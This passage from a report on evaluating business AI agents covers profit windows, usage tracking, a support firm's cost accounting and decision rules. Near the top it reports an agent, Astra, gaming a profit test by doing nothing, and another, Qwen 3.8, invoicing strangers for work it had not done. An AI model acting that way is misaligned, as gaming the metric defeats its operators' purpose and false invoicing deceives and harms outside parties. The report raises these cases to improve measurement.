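| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Measuring profit over too short a period can reward an agent for not trying. In a test where AI ran 15 real companies for 77 hours, Astra came first although it sold nothing. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). All 15 companies lost money, so a business that had done nothing would have beaten them. This isn't strong evidence that the models are bad at business, because most new businesses spend money before they earn any, and few would show a profit after three days.

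Profit also leaves out harm to other people. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour experiment in which seven agents each got $300 and were told to make as much money as possible. One agent, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and none of the agents earned anything. If the strangers had paid, Qwen would have been by far the most profitable agent.

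The experiment also shows why accounts should include the cost of running the agent. The seven agents spent about $360 on purchases and other transactions and about $2,800 on AI models, so an account of the transactions alone would have missed almost 90% of the loss.

### When people stop using an agent

Falling use can reveal a problem before it appears in the accounts. If employees go back to doing a job by hand, they may have found that checking the agent takes longer than doing the work. Young proposes tracking use with records companies already have. The method sorts a group of employees into five stages, from never having tried a tool to using it continuously for substantial work. It compares the tool's log with a list of everyone who has access, because employees who never tried the tool don't appear in the log.

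Once a group has properly adopted a tool, Young suggests treating a fall in use to below 40% of its earlier level as a warning. It is also a warning if a few enthusiasts account for most of the use, since the benefit could disappear if they leave. A steady number of users isn't enough to show success. ActivTrak figures cited by Young suggest that 82% of AI users keep using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% make it a consistent part of their work.

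These thresholds are only proposals. Young tested the method on simulated employees, but he designed both their behavior and the thresholds. He acknowledges that the test can't show whether the method would correctly diagnose a real company. An organization could reasonably treat a drop in usage as a reason to ask employees what went wrong, but not as proof that the agent failed.

The method also doesn't work for agents that act without a person starting each task, as Young points out. Suppose an accounting team asks an agent 200 times a month to match invoices, then sets it to run by itself every night. Requests fall to zero although the agent now does all the matching. They would also fall to zero if the team had gone back to its spreadsheets. To tell these cases apart, the organization has to count how many invoices the agent still matches and how many of those employees match again by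 hand.

At the support firm, customers who write in always reach the agent first, so the number of conversations is a poor measure of whether they want to use it. The share who immediately ask for a person is a better one. If that share rises from month to month, customers may be losing patience with the agent.

### What the support agent really saves

Before the support firm deployed the agent, employees handled all 10,000 contacts at a cost of $6 each. Now the agent's supplier charges $1 for each of the 7,000 counted resolutions. Employees still handle 4,400 contacts, which are the 3,000 that the agent didn't close and the 1,400 in which the customer wrote again. The 3,000 include customers who left before getting an answer, because employees now follow up with them. Each of the 4,400 costs $8, because the agent has taken many of the easy contacts and employees have to read what it has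 already told the customer.

| | Old process | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's fees | None | 7,000 × $1 = $7,000 |
| Contacts that employees handle | 10,000 × $6 = $60,000 | 4,400 × $8 = $35,200 |
| Checking the agent's work | None | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $60,000 | $47,200 |
| Problems solved | 8,000 | 7,800 |

The firm saves $12,800, or 21%. Its dashboard shows a saving of $35,000, because it assumes that each of the 7,000 counted resolutions replaced $6 of an employee's time with a $1 fee. The dashboard leaves out $11,200 for the 1,400 contacts that came back, $6,000 because the other 3,000 cost $2 more each, and $5,000 for checking:

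$35,000 − $11,200 − $6,000 − $5,000 = $12,800.

The firm saves even the $12,800 only if it makes use of the time the agent frees. The cost of handling contacts falls by $24,800, but if the same employees work the same shifts, the firm still pays them $60,000. With the agent's fees and the cost of checking, it would then spend $72,000, 20% more than before. To break even, it has to cut or find other necessary work for at least 48% of the freed time, since $12,000 ÷ $24,800 ≈ 0.48. Before the launch, the firm had marked the use of freed time as its most doubtful assumption.

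The account also leaves out the cost of extra phone calls and mistakes, which the firm had promised to include. To meet its target of a 15% saving, the firm must keep its total cost to $51,000 or less, so these can add at most $3,800. It should also compare any one-time cost of introducing the agent with the monthly saving. If setup cost $100,000, for example, the firm would need about eight months to recover it.

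### The price of 200 unsolved problems

The agent leaves 200 more problems unsolved than the old process did. The saving disappears if each of these costs the firm more than

$12,800 ÷ 200 = $64.

A customer with an unsolved problem may demand a refund, complain in public or leave. In the firm's records from last year, an unsolved problem made a customer six percentage points more likely to leave within a year. Counting only lost customers, the average cost of an unsolved problem would reach $64 if each lost customer cost the firm about $1,070 in future profit (6% of $1,070 is about $64). A firm that sells cheap phone cases would probably still come out ahead, but one that sells business software on long contracts could easily lose money.

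Given the trial's margin of error after one month, the 200 could be anywhere from 40 to 360, so the break-even cost could be anywhere from $320 down to about $36. After six months with the same average result, the break-even range would narrow to between about $95 and $48.

The firm should report the total cost and the number of problems solved separately, because a low cost per solved problem can hide many unsolved ones. The cost per solved problem fell from $7.50 to $6.05, but the firm could lower it much further by dismissing its support employees and stopping all checks. The agent alone would solve 4,900 problems for $7,000, or $1.43 each, and more than half the customers would still have their problem.

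Comparing the resources agents use without looking at their results can be even more misleading. Salman and colleagues compared two agents on 23 detailed test tasks and found that one did at least as well as the other, with no more time or memory, on 18 of them. Both agents failed on ten of those 18, so the apparent winner had only used less time or memory to fail.

### Expand, change, stop or keep measuring

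An organization can now compare its quick measure, such as the number of resolutions, with the outcome it wanted. In the table below, "improved" means that the difference from what would have happened without the agent met the threshold the organization had set in advance.

| Quick measure | Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Improved | Expand in stages and keep a holdout group |
| Improved | Did not improve | Change the agent and stop using the measure to choose versions; stop the agent if the change doesn't help |
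| Did not improve | Improved | Keep the agent, change the measure and find out where the benefit comes from |
| Did not improve | Did not improve | Stop, unless a specific and affordable fix is available |
| Either result | Too uncertain to judge | Keep measuring until the date set in advance |

Confirmed cases of unacceptable harm override the table, even if every measure has improved.

Expanding in stages matters because good average results may not carry over to new work. An agent that handles delivery questions well may be bad at billing disputes, and the employees who caught its mistakes may have less time to do so as contacts increase. An organization should also stop measuring at some point. If the possible saving is small, another six months of trials could cost more than the answer is worth, and the organization may do better to stop using the agent, or to keep it and accept the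 risk.

After one month, the support firm belongs in the last row. Its cost has fallen by more than 15%, but it can't yet tell whether the share of problems solved has fallen by more than the one point the firm allows. If the fall is still two points after six months, the firm's rule is to stop the agent unless the chief operating officer gives written reasons for modifying the agent and continuing to use it.

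There is a reasonable case for modifying it, because the firm needs to solve only 100 more problems to meet its limit. An estimated 700 of the 5,600 customers who didn't write again still have their problem. The remaining $3,800 would pay for 475 follow-up calls at $8 each. If employees called a random selection of these customers, they would find about 59 who still have a problem. Employees solve about two-thirds of the contacts they now handle, and at that rate they would solve about 39 of the 59, which is fewer than the 100 the firm needs.

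To solve 100 problems, the firm would have to choose 475 customers of whom about a third still had their problem. The auditors' records may help it choose them, for instance if most silent failures involve refunds. The firm could instead send the kinds of contact that the agent handles worst straight to employees. It should test either change against the old process before claiming to have fixed the problem. If neither works, it should follow its rule and stop the agent, even if the $12,800 looks good.

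### What to report

Other people can count an organization's result properly only if they know how the organization arrived at it. A useful report fits on one page and includes the following:

- The intended result and thresholds, with the date when the organization wrote them down and any later changes. The support firm would report that it met its cost threshold and, if the six-month result confirms the first, that it missed its threshold for problems solved.
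- The agent's version, the dates of the trial and what the agent could do without approval. Readers need this to judge whether the result is out of date.
- All the cases sent to the agent, including abandoned ones and those it passed to a person, and the number of cases excluded. For the support firm, this means reporting results out of 10,000 instead of only the contacts that the agent closed.
- The definition of success, the waiting period, and who checked the results. The supplier's count can appear too, as long as the report gives the checked figure next to it.
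- The comparison and the range of uncertainty. "A fall of 2 points, probably between 0.4 and 3.6" is much more useful than "no major change in quality".
- Every cost, including supervision, correction and time that the organization saved on paper but didn't use.
- The worst errors, one by one, along with any known harm to people outside the trial.
- The decision and the reason for it. If the organization stopped the agent, it should add when it did so and how much it had spent.

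Companies have little reason to publish their failures, and a supplier's contract may forbid them from publishing prices. They could still share these details with a trade association or with researchers who combine many companies' results without naming the companies. Researchers would need reports on agents that companies stopped using as well as on successful ones.
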